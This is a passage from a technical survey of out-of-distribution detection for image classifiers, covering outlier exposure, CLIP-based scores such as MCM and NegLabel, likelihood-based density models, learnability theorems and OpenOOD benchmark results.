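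Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Averaged over 21 detectors, out-of-distribution detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level reached by the standard training method, then declined slightly as more elaborate methods raised accuracy further. The decline was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE, which depend on particular patterns of activation. A detector that works well on one version of a network may therefore need retesting after the network is retrained, even if the new version is more accurate.

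## Detectors given example outliers or class names

Post-hoc scores fail when the classifier never learned the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input, as with the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment. Some methods try to address this by giving the model more information. They either add images of objects outside the known classes to the training set or start from a model that has already learned from captioned web images to match many words with pictures.

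### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a classifier on its usual data and on an auxiliary set of outliers at the same time. The loss is

L = mean over ID data of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · mean over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)]

Here p_c is the probability the classifier gives to class c, y is the correct class, and K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an airplane probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second term is 1.20 before weighting. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5. After training, the detector uses a softmax score, as before.

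The training outliers have to differ from the test outliers, or the test would be too easy. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used a large collection of small web pictures and removed the CIFAR images from it. With λ = 0.5 and ten passes of fine-tuning, the average AUROC of MSP rose from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 on CIFAR-100. Training with natural photographs as outliers also helped a house-number classifier detect emojis.

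The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as using the whole collection, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Adding noise to ID images didn't help either, because the classifier learned to recognize only that particular noise.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most of their semantic-shift datasets, though not on handwritten digits. But it also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it cut accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. The covariate-shifted images came from two other photograph collections with the same classes and from CIFAR-10 pictures with added blur, fog, snow and other corruptions. Accuracy depends only on which class ranks first, so the training must have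 changed some of the classifier's answers, not just lowered its confidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, report choosing λ so that the effect on classification accuracy was negligible. Li and colleagues used the same weight of 0.5, but they trained from scratch for 100 passes, with two outliers for every ID image in a batch. Gentler fine-tuning might therefore reduce accuracy less. Anyone who uses outlier exposure should still measure accuracy on both shifted and clean images, because a classifier trained to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images may also make them on blurred images of cats.

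Some recent work attributes the problem to the uniform target. Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and the outlier is a school bus. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uniform target left school buses closer to cats than to trucks in the model's predictions. AOE replaces it with the model's own prediction, softened by a temperature T that is learned during training. If the logits for the bus are 4 for truck and 1 each for cat and dog, the ordinary softmax (T = 1) gives truck 0.91. At T = 4, the target becomes 0.51 for truck and 0.24 for each of the others, which is less confident but still ranks truck first. As T approaches infinity, the target becomes uniform.

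Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, AOE lowered FPR95 by 0.6 to 2.5 points in five of six comparisons and by 9.1 points in the sixth. Both the largest and the smallest gains were on CIFAR-100, with 9.1 points for far-OOD inputs and 0.6 for near-OOD inputs. AOE seems to help a little, but perhaps not because it preserves the resemblance between outliers and known classes, the reason given. Near-OOD inputs resemble the known classes more, so the gain should then have been larger for them.

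*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) works on the features instead of using a uniform target. It learns one set of main directions for ID features and another for outlier features, and retrains the network so that the two sets overlap as little as possible. The score is the error in reconstructing an input from the outlier directions minus the error in reconstructing it from the ID directions. ViM also measures what the ID directions leave out, but it doesn't use outlier directions.

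### An extra class for everything else

A uniform prediction is an ambiguous way to express "neither", because a photograph containing two known classes, a cat and a dog, might also get 0.5 and 0.5. Adding a (K+1)-th class, trained on the outliers, lets the classifier distinguish the two cases.

An extra class for "everything else" is difficult to learn because its members have no common appearance. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, then tested it on the remaining classes. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

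Using only two classes of outliers makes this a harsh test. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection with outlier exposure improved considerably as they went from ten outlier classes to thirty, then leveled off. An extra "reject" class would presumably benefit from variety as well, but when they tried one with their much broader outliers, it still did worse than pushing the ordinary outputs toward a uniform distribution on outliers.

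An extra class for outliers makes most sense when the designers know which outliers will appear. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors on plant diseases, adds a sixth output to a five-class classifier and calls the result an "upper bound of sorts" on what is possible with known, labeled outliers. Designers may come close to knowing this for a greenhouse camera, but Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where they don't, because the unfamiliar objects are different each time.

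### Making outliers from familiar data

If no suitable images exist, a method can generate outliers. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced virtual outlier synthesis, which generates them as feature vectors instead of images, because features have far fewer dimensions than pixels and are easier to sample. Du and colleagues developed it mainly for object detectors, but it also works with classifiers.

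During training, VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with one covariance matrix for all of them, as the Mahalanobis detector does. It draws vectors from these Gaussians and keeps only those with a probability density below a small threshold ε. These virtual outliers lie at the edges of the classes. The final layer turns each one into logits, which give an energy E. A small network φ then converts the energy into a probability of being familiar:

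q = 1 / (1 + e^(φ(E)))

The extra loss is −log q for real training examples and −log(1 − q) for virtual outliers. VOS adds it, with a weight, to the ordinary loss, so the classifier learns its task and the boundary around its classes at the same time. At test time, VOS uses q as the score.

VOS generates its virtual outliers entirely from ID features, so they add no new information about the world. They can tighten the boundary around cats, but if the network gives dogs the same features as cats, dogs will still fall inside it. VOS also depends on the Gaussian assumption, which Sun and colleagues rejected for one trained network using a statistical test. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average FPR95 of 41.3% for VOS on ImageNet, slightly worse than the 39.9% for the plain energy score.

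Real outliers also work better than early synthetic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier alongside a generative network that produced images near the boundaries between classes. This raised AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, and fine-tuning on real web pictures then raised it to 0.972. Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, and *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) compares its method with two that use diffusion models. One of them, Dream-OOD, slightly alters the text embedding of a class name and generates a picture from the result. Such methods bring in outside knowledge, because the generator was trained on far more than the ID data. *BootOOD* (2025) returns to making outliers from ID features, on the grounds that even a carefully chosen outlier set may not match the fine distinctions of a near-OOD task.

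### Comparing images with class names

CLIP-style models need no outlier pictures. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture as a cat or a dog, one compares its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "this is a photo of a cat" and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on the task's own pictures.

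Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turn these similarities into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM):

MCM(x) = max_i e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class i, and τ is a temperature. This is MSP with cosines in place of logits. It assumes that a familiar image matches one name clearly better than the rest, while an unfamiliar image matches all of them about equally badly.

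The softmax is more useful here than in an ordinary classifier. CLIP's cosines fall in a narrow range, typically about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one, and the highest cosines of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. The softmax reflects the gap between an image's highest cosine and its others, which separates the two groups. In Jiang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, zero-shot CLIP had an average FPR95 of 43.9% with MCM and 82.2% with energy. After they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, the order reversed, with 69.6% for MSP and 39.9% for energy.

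### NegLabel

MCM still only compares the known classes with each other. A picture of an airplane may match "cat" somewhat better than "dog", and nothing in the formula registers that it matches "airplane" better than either. Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, adds names from outside the label set, called negative labels, to the denominator:

S(x) = Σ_known e^(s/τ) / (Σ_known e^(s/τ) + Σ_negative e^(s/τ))

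A score near 1 means that the known names account for nearly all of the match. The table gives invented cosines for three photographs, with "cat" and "dog" as the known names and τ = 0.01 for both scores.

| Photograph | cat | dog | airplane | fox | MCM | NegLabel with "airplane" | NegLabel with "airplane" and "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
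| Airplane | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fox | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Dividing the fox's cosines by 0.01 gives 22, 26, 10 and 30. With both negative labels, the score is (e²² + e²⁶) / (e²² + e²⁶ + e¹⁰ + e³⁰), or about 0.02. Without the label "fox", the e³⁰ term disappears and the score is almost exactly 1. MCM gives the cat and the fox the same score.

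The numerator sums over all the known class names instead of using only the best match. A husky that CLIP can't tell from a malamute therefore still scores high if both breeds are known classes. Jiang and colleagues credit this sum for NegLabel's better results under covariate shift, when CLIP confuses the known classes more often.

NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet, a large lexical database. It measures how far each noun and adjective is from the known class names in CLIP's text space and keeps the 10,000 most distant words. It then splits these words into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores, so that one accidental match has less effect on the result. On ImageNet, its FPR95 averaged 25.4%, compared with 43.9% for MCM. NegLabel's FPR95 ranged from 1.9% on pictures of plants to 43.6% on textures.

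Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why having many negative labels helps. Suppose each label matches a familiar image with probability 1% and an unfamiliar one with probability 1.2%. With 1,000 independent labels, the expected counts are 10 and 12 matches, and random variation (a standard deviation of about 3) easily hides the difference. With 10,000 labels, the expected counts are 100 and 120, and the standard deviation is only about 10. But real labels aren't independent, and later labels on the list are closer to the known classes. FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000.

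### Which names to add

The rule for choosing the words selects names far from every known class, so for a cat-and-dog task it would probably discard "fox", the name needed to flag the fox photograph as an outlier.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, keep the formula but ask a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. They discard any that are already class names, which leaves about 19,600 labels. On their own benchmark of hard near-OOD images, these labels lowered the average FPR95 of eight models from 74.6% with WordNet names to 58.6%. An earlier method, EOE, asked a language model for plausible outlier categories for the label set as a whole.

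If a language model suggests "tabby" as a negative label closely related to "cat", removing exact class names won't catch it, and the detector may flag tabby cats as out-of-distribution. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to object detectors, is more cautious. It has a language model write candidate labels, then keeps those least similar to the known names.

Other revisions change how the distance is measured. NegLabel selects words by comparing text with text but scores images by comparing them with text, an inconsistency that *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) criticizes. *TINS* (2026) instead averages the features of a few training images from each class and picks WordNet names far from those averages. Jiang and colleagues had considered choosing names this way but ruled it out because a zero-shot detector has no training images, an objection that doesn't apply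 when a few images per class are available.

### What "out-of-distribution" means for a web-trained model

CLIP's training data almost certainly included many images of airplanes and foxes, so neither would be out-of-distribution (OOD) for CLIP under the usual definition, which compares an input with the training distribution. Ming and colleagues therefore define in-distribution (ID) classes by the task's list of names and count everything else as OOD, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) likewise defines the task relative to a set of candidate categories. Miyai and colleagues call this a significant shift in how the problem is defined.

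The usage isn't universal. *OODBench* (2026) still defines semantic shift for vision-language models as the appearance of labels that had zero probability in training. This definition is closer to the original meaning, but it is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the web, because outsiders can rarely establish that a class was absent from the training data.

Defining OOD by the label list has practical advantages. Adding "airplane" to the list makes airplanes ID without retraining, and a blurred cat stays ID because "cat" is still on the list. This definition also weakens Li and colleagues' main objection, because CLIP has learned from captions what distinguishes an airplane from cats and dogs.

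A detector like NegLabel recognizes things that CLIP has learned but that fall outside the task's classes, which is a different ability from detecting something new. Its benchmark results mostly measure the first ability, since the test images show plants, scenes and textures that have ordinary names and probably appeared in CLIP's pretraining data. NegLabel might still flag an object missing from that data if the object matches some negative label better than any known class, but CLIP's training doesn't ensure that it will.

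## Density models and the limits on what a detector can learn

A detector can work without a classifier by modeling p(x), the distribution of the ID inputs, and flagging any input that has low likelihood under the model. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 as a safeguard for neural networks. It seems more direct than the post-hoc scores because it depends only on how common such inputs are, not on which label fits them best.

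Deep generative models made the idea practical for images. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A flow such as Glow uses an invertible function f to turn an image x into a vector that should follow a Gaussian distribution, so that

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_z is the Gaussian density. The second term, called the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate images from hidden variables, and researchers have to approximate their densities. An input's likelihood is the density that a model gives it.

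### House numbers with higher likelihoods than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood it assigned to pictures from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the average log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher for house numbers. A detector that flags low likelihoods would accept them more readily than photographs like those the model was trained on.

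PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal. So did Glow when trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, or trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods of all. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, so the effect was not symmetric.

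### Explanations for the reversal

In the original Glow model, the volume term accounted for the house numbers' advantage. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version in which this term is the same for every image, the reversal remained. They explained it for this version by comparing the two datasets. The pixel values have roughly the same averages in both, but they vary less in the house numbers. A second-order approximation around the shared average gives

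average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

H contains the second derivatives of log p, and each Σ is the covariance of a dataset's pixels. In this version of Glow, the curvature is negative and the house-number images have the smaller variances, so the right-hand side is positive whatever weights training produces.

A one-dimensional Gaussian shows why. With mean 0 and variance 1, it gives data with mean 0 and variance v an average log density of −0.92 − v/2. That is −1.42 for data that match the model (v = 1) but −1.04 for data bunched around the mean (v = 0.25). Over 3,072 independent values, the difference adds up to 1,152. If this explanation is right, fading images toward mid-gray should raise their likelihood, and it did for both datasets. The approximation is crude, though, and the result for constant-volume flows doesn't automatically extend to PixelCNN.

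In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) traced the problem in PixelCNN-style models to image backgrounds. In a model trained on clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits are mostly black background, which is easy to predict, so they get high likelihoods. Ren and colleagues found a similar confounder in a model of bacterial DNA, where a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C.

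Li and colleagues also point to the architecture of flows, citing a 2020 analysis by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson that found flows tend to learn correlations between nearby pixels instead of image content. These explanations fit together fairly well, because in all of them the likelihood mostly reflects how simple or regular the pixels are. The reversal seems to be much less common outside images, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) is about its rarity in tabular data.

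### Correcting for the background

Ren and colleagues' remedy is to train a second, "background" model on damaged copies of the training data, in which typically 10% to 20% of the pixels or DNA letters have been replaced at random. This destroys most of the meaningful structure but keeps the general statistics. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose a shirt has a log-likelihood of −1,300 under the main model and −1,400 under the background model, while a digit has −950 and −940. The digit has the higher likelihood under both models, but the shirt has the higher log-likelihood ratio (+100 against −10) because the main model has learned something about shirts that the background model hasn't.

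On images, the correction raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. On bacteria, the improvement was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755, but the corrected score still beat every classifier-based detector in the comparison. The bacteria test is arguably the most realistic of the three, since its OOD classes were discovered after the known ones. Ren and colleagues tuned the method on other OOD data, such as grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures for the house-number test, so using it requires some idea of what OOD inputs look like.

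### Typical sets

Another response is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with low ones. In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and variance 1 in each, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units away because there is so little space near the center. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. This might explain why Glow, when trained on CIFAR-10, never generates house numbers even though it gives them high likelihoods.

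Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for a batch of M inputs:

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

H is the average of −log p over the training data. The test flags the batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold set using batches of held-out ID data. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, and it wrongly flagged 1% of ID batches.

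The reliance on batches is a serious limitation on the road, where a detector must be able to recognize a single strange object. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the same statistic to single images and reports significant gains in detecting house numbers, using a more recent type of model. But larger batches and better models don't help if ID and OOD inputs have the same likelihoods. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities, the likelihoods of CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the celebrity photographs, and Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the test couldn't separate the two. The test also flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches as different from CIFAR-10, even at a batch size of M = 150.

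Li and colleagues object that whether a point is "typical" depends on which property one measures. In the Gaussian example, the center is atypical when measured by distance from the center, but typical when measured by the average of its coordinates, which is 0. The point (1, 1, …, 1) is at exactly the typical distance, but its coordinates average 1, about 55 standard deviations from the average expected for a random sample. The 2019 test measures typicality by the likelihood, which has its own problems.

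### Why p(x) is only half of the answer

If a share π of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular input x is one of them:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = π/(1 − π) · p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

A density model estimates only p(x | ID), which is the p(x) of the earlier formulas. Li and colleagues point out that this leaves the ratio undetermined, because p(x | OOD) could be anything. In the 2018 figures, pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, but 2.057 under one trained on house numbers. The difference is about 1,020 bits per picture, so comparing the two models would identify a typical house number with near certainty, despite its high likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model.

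Thresholding p(x) amounts to assuming that p(x | OOD) is the same everywhere, and that assumption depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has density 1. If someone records y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2√y). The input x = 0.1 now has density 5 and x = 0.9 has density 0.56, although the inputs are the same. The ratio of p(x) to p(x | OOD) doesn't change, because both densities are multiplied by the same conversion factor, which cancels.

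The background model in Ren and colleagues' method can be understood as a guess at p(x | OOD). The method should work well when real OOD inputs fit that guess better than the ID data do.

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows that a worse density model can be a better detector. The ID data follow N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow N(2,1). The detector scores each input by its density under a model N(μ,1), so inputs closer to μ are rated as more familiar. Setting μ = 0 reproduces the ID distribution exactly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. This detector makes mistakes such as rating −2 as less familiar than 1.5, although 1.5 is far more likely to be the OOD input. The density ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID) is e^(2x−2), which is 0.002 at −2 and 2.7 at 1.5.

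Moving μ to −1 makes the model fit the ID data worse but raises AUROC to 0.919. As μ goes to −∞, the detector ranks smaller numbers as more likely to be ID. The density ratio gives the same ranking, and AUROC reaches its maximum of 0.921.

Choosing such a μ requires knowing that the OOD data lie to the right. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, the detector with μ at −∞ would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the accurate model would still have 0.855. The example shows that fitting the ID data more closely doesn't necessarily improve detection, but it isn't a reason to prefer bad density models, because the best detector depends on information that the ID data don't contain.

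### Tests on real images

Li and colleagues looked for the same conflict in three kinds of models. They fitted the mixture of Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis detector to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The likelihood of ID test data fell, but the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

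They trained RealNVP, an earlier flow, in several sizes on celebrity photographs and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The models with the lowest ID likelihoods were poor detectors. As the likelihoods rose, detection improved at first, then got worse.

The third model was a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its average error at this task gives an approximate bound on the likelihood. Using this error to detect out-of-distribution images worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on the texture dataset, presumably because removing noise from a regular pattern doesn't require recognizing it.

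These tests cover few datasets, and the Gaussian mixture result in particular might not hold for other OOD data. But they make it doubtful that better image generators alone will solve the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that partly trained flows can be enough for detection, although it uses scores computed layer by layer instead of the plain likelihood. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), recent methods increasingly use the models' internal representations instead of likelihoods of the raw data.

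Detection is difficult partly because someone has to decide which differences should count. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate density model would rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat. That doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats. A model that recorded only "dog" or "cat" would suit them better, but choosing that level of detail requires knowing what they want to detect.

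### What a learner would have to guarantee

The one-dimensional example had a single known OOD distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask what an algorithm can achieve when it has to prepare for many. The algorithm receives n labelled examples from the ID distribution and no OOD examples. It must then choose a detector h from a fixed family, such as all the functions that a certain neural network can compute. The detector's risk is

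R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

R_in is the average loss on ID inputs, where both false alarms and wrong labels count as errors. R_out is the average loss on OOD inputs, and α is the share of inputs that are OOD. The algorithm isn't given α.

Fang and colleagues fix a set of possible cases, each consisting of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best detector in the family as n grows, in every case and for every α. A single bound on the rate of convergence must hold for all cases and all values of α. This standard is demanding because the algorithm is compared with a detector chosen with knowledge of the OOD distribution.

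### Why overlap makes this impossible

Suppose some photographs are so blurred that they might show either a dog, which is a known class, or a fox, which isn't. These photographs make up 20% of the ID inputs and 20% of the OOD inputs. If 1% of all inputs are OOD, accepting the blurred photographs causes errors on 0.2% of inputs, while flagging them causes errors on 19.8%. If 99% of inputs are OOD, these figures are reversed. The training data are the same in both situations, so the algorithm can't adapt its answer, even with more ID data.

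Fang and colleagues state this as a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

Each minimum is over the whole family of detectors. The condition requires a single detector to match both the best detector for ID inputs and the best detector for OOD inputs. If the family contains one detector that makes no errors on ID inputs and another that flags every input as OOD, the right-hand side is 0. If the ID and OOD distributions overlap, every detector makes some errors on the shared inputs, so the left-hand side is above 0 and the condition fails.

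AUROC doesn't depend on α, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. When the ID data again follow N(0,1) and the OOD data follow N(2,1), the best ranking has an AUROC of 0.921. If the OOD data follow N(−2,1) instead, the opposite ranking is best and has the same AUROC. An algorithm that has seen only ID data must choose one ranking for both cases. On an even mixture of the two, its highest possible AUROC is 0.855, which it achieves by ranking inputs by their distance from 0.

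### Why separation alone is not enough

Fang and colleagues show that the problem remains even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap, provided the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can divide into "accept" and "flag" in every possible way. Any larger set of points can be divided in some way that no detector in the family can produce. If the ID and OOD inputs lie on opposite sides of such a division, no detector in the family handles both well. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. The theorem also needs two mild conditions, that some detector in the family can flag any given point and that detectors can accept unlimited numbers of points.

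For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable with some network architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In the finite case, an algorithm can in effect accept the inputs in its training data and flag the rest, provided that the network is large enough to represent the result. With enough training data, the accepted inputs will include nearly every one that occurs with any real frequency. The number of possible digital images is finite, but this doesn't help in practice because there are about 10^7398 possible color images of CIFAR-10's size.

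Other conditions limit the cases that the algorithm must handle. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector performs close to the best possible on that distribution and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable if the input space is bounded and closed, ID and OOD inputs are at least some minimum distance apart, and the ID classes are learnable. Under those conditions, the nearest-neighbor detector of Sun and colleagues is guaranteed to succeed with enough data. Fang and colleagues regard this separated case as a model of far-OOD detection. They suggest that near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and they leave open when such tasks are learnable.

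### A weaker guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every case in the set, while non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the case, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a detector that is probably good.

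Suppose OOD inputs are always more than a distance τ from any ID input, and the algorithm knows τ. It can accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest, so it never accepts an OOD input. If the ID inputs form 10 equally common, tight clusters that are far apart, about 30 training examples are enough to accept 95% of ID inputs on average. With 10,000 clusters, it takes about 30,000. No fixed number of examples is enough for every ID distribution, so the problem is non-uniformly but not uniformly learnable. It becomes uniformly learnable if there is a known limit on how widely the ID inputs can spread.

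Garov and Chaudhuri's main results are as follows.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs are separate | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the spread of ID inputs has a known limit |
| They are separate, and the ID or OOD density changes smoothly | Yes | If the spread of ID inputs has a known limit |
| They are separate, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
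| They are separate, the ID region is convex, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility result because it holds for non-uniform learnability and without any limit on the family of detectors. However many examples the algorithm has, an unseen point between two of them might belong to either distribution. If half of all inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below 25% in every case. The proof also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough when the family contains a perfect detector. The counterexample is a simple family in which each detector flags a single point on a line segment.

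The smoothness assumption is probably the most useful for near-OOD detection, since it doesn't require a gap. It requires Hölder continuity with known constants, which limits how abruptly a density can change. If the OOD density is smooth, it has to be low close to the ID region, so an algorithm can safely accept small neighborhoods around the training examples. If the ID density is smooth, it has to fall toward zero near the OOD region, so the algorithm can estimate the density and accept only the places where it is high. Thresholding p(x) is therefore sound under this assumption. The house-number result is consistent with this, because the guarantee requires separate distributions and an accurate enough density estimate, and doesn't specify how many images that estimate would take.

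### How the theorems bear on real detectors

"Not learnable" means that no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector in every case. Detectors can still do better than chance. In the Gaussian example, the unavoidable loss was the difference between 0.921 and 0.855. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks are more favorable than the worst case. This is plausible, but they leave testing it to future work.

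The positive results are also weaker than they may appear. Fang and colleagues prove that some algorithm can find a good detector among functions of the form used by the softmax, ODIN and energy scores, and they present this as theoretical support for those scores. But ordinary classifier training is not designed to find that detector, and it may give dogs the same features as cats when dogs are not a known class. Similarly, a detector that works on features cannot use a gap of τ between images if the network has removed that gap. The number of neighborhoods needed to cover the ID inputs can also grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

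All of these theorems assume that the algorithm has only ID data. Example outliers and class names provide information about what OOD inputs may look like, so the impossibility results don't directly apply to detectors that use them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere and different situations need different algorithms. Good results on a few OOD datasets are therefore evidence of how a detector performs on similar inputs, but the theorems give no general reason to expect the same performance on other inputs.

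## How detectors perform on image benchmarks

Nobody can tell from theory alone which detector will work on a given problem, so researchers compare detectors on benchmarks. The results also depend on which test images the researchers choose and what data they use to tune the detectors.

### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark pairs one ID dataset with several OOD datasets. In the ImageNet benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set as the ID test data. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures from 980 other classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 pictures. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (pictures of plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (a varied collection of photographs). The benchmark measures each detector's AUROC on every OOD set and reports averages for the near and far groups.

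Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as ODIN's temperature or ReAct's cap. In early papers, researchers often chose these settings using test images, which makes a detector look better than it will be in use. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation data, which for ImageNet includes 5,000 ID and 1,763 OOD images. The OOD images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies a test set, so the separation isn't complete.

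Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. The table gives AUROCs for some of the post-hoc ones, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
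| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH was the best post-hoc method on ImageNet but did much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its advantage over MSP was larger on far-OOD inputs (0.105) than on near-OOD inputs (0.022).

Training on outliers helped mainly when the test images resembled them. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the best near-OOD AUROC (0.883) after training on images similar to those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.814, well below the 0.884 of RotPred, which uses no outliers and trains the network to also predict an image's rotation.

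### ImageNet objects in the OOD sets

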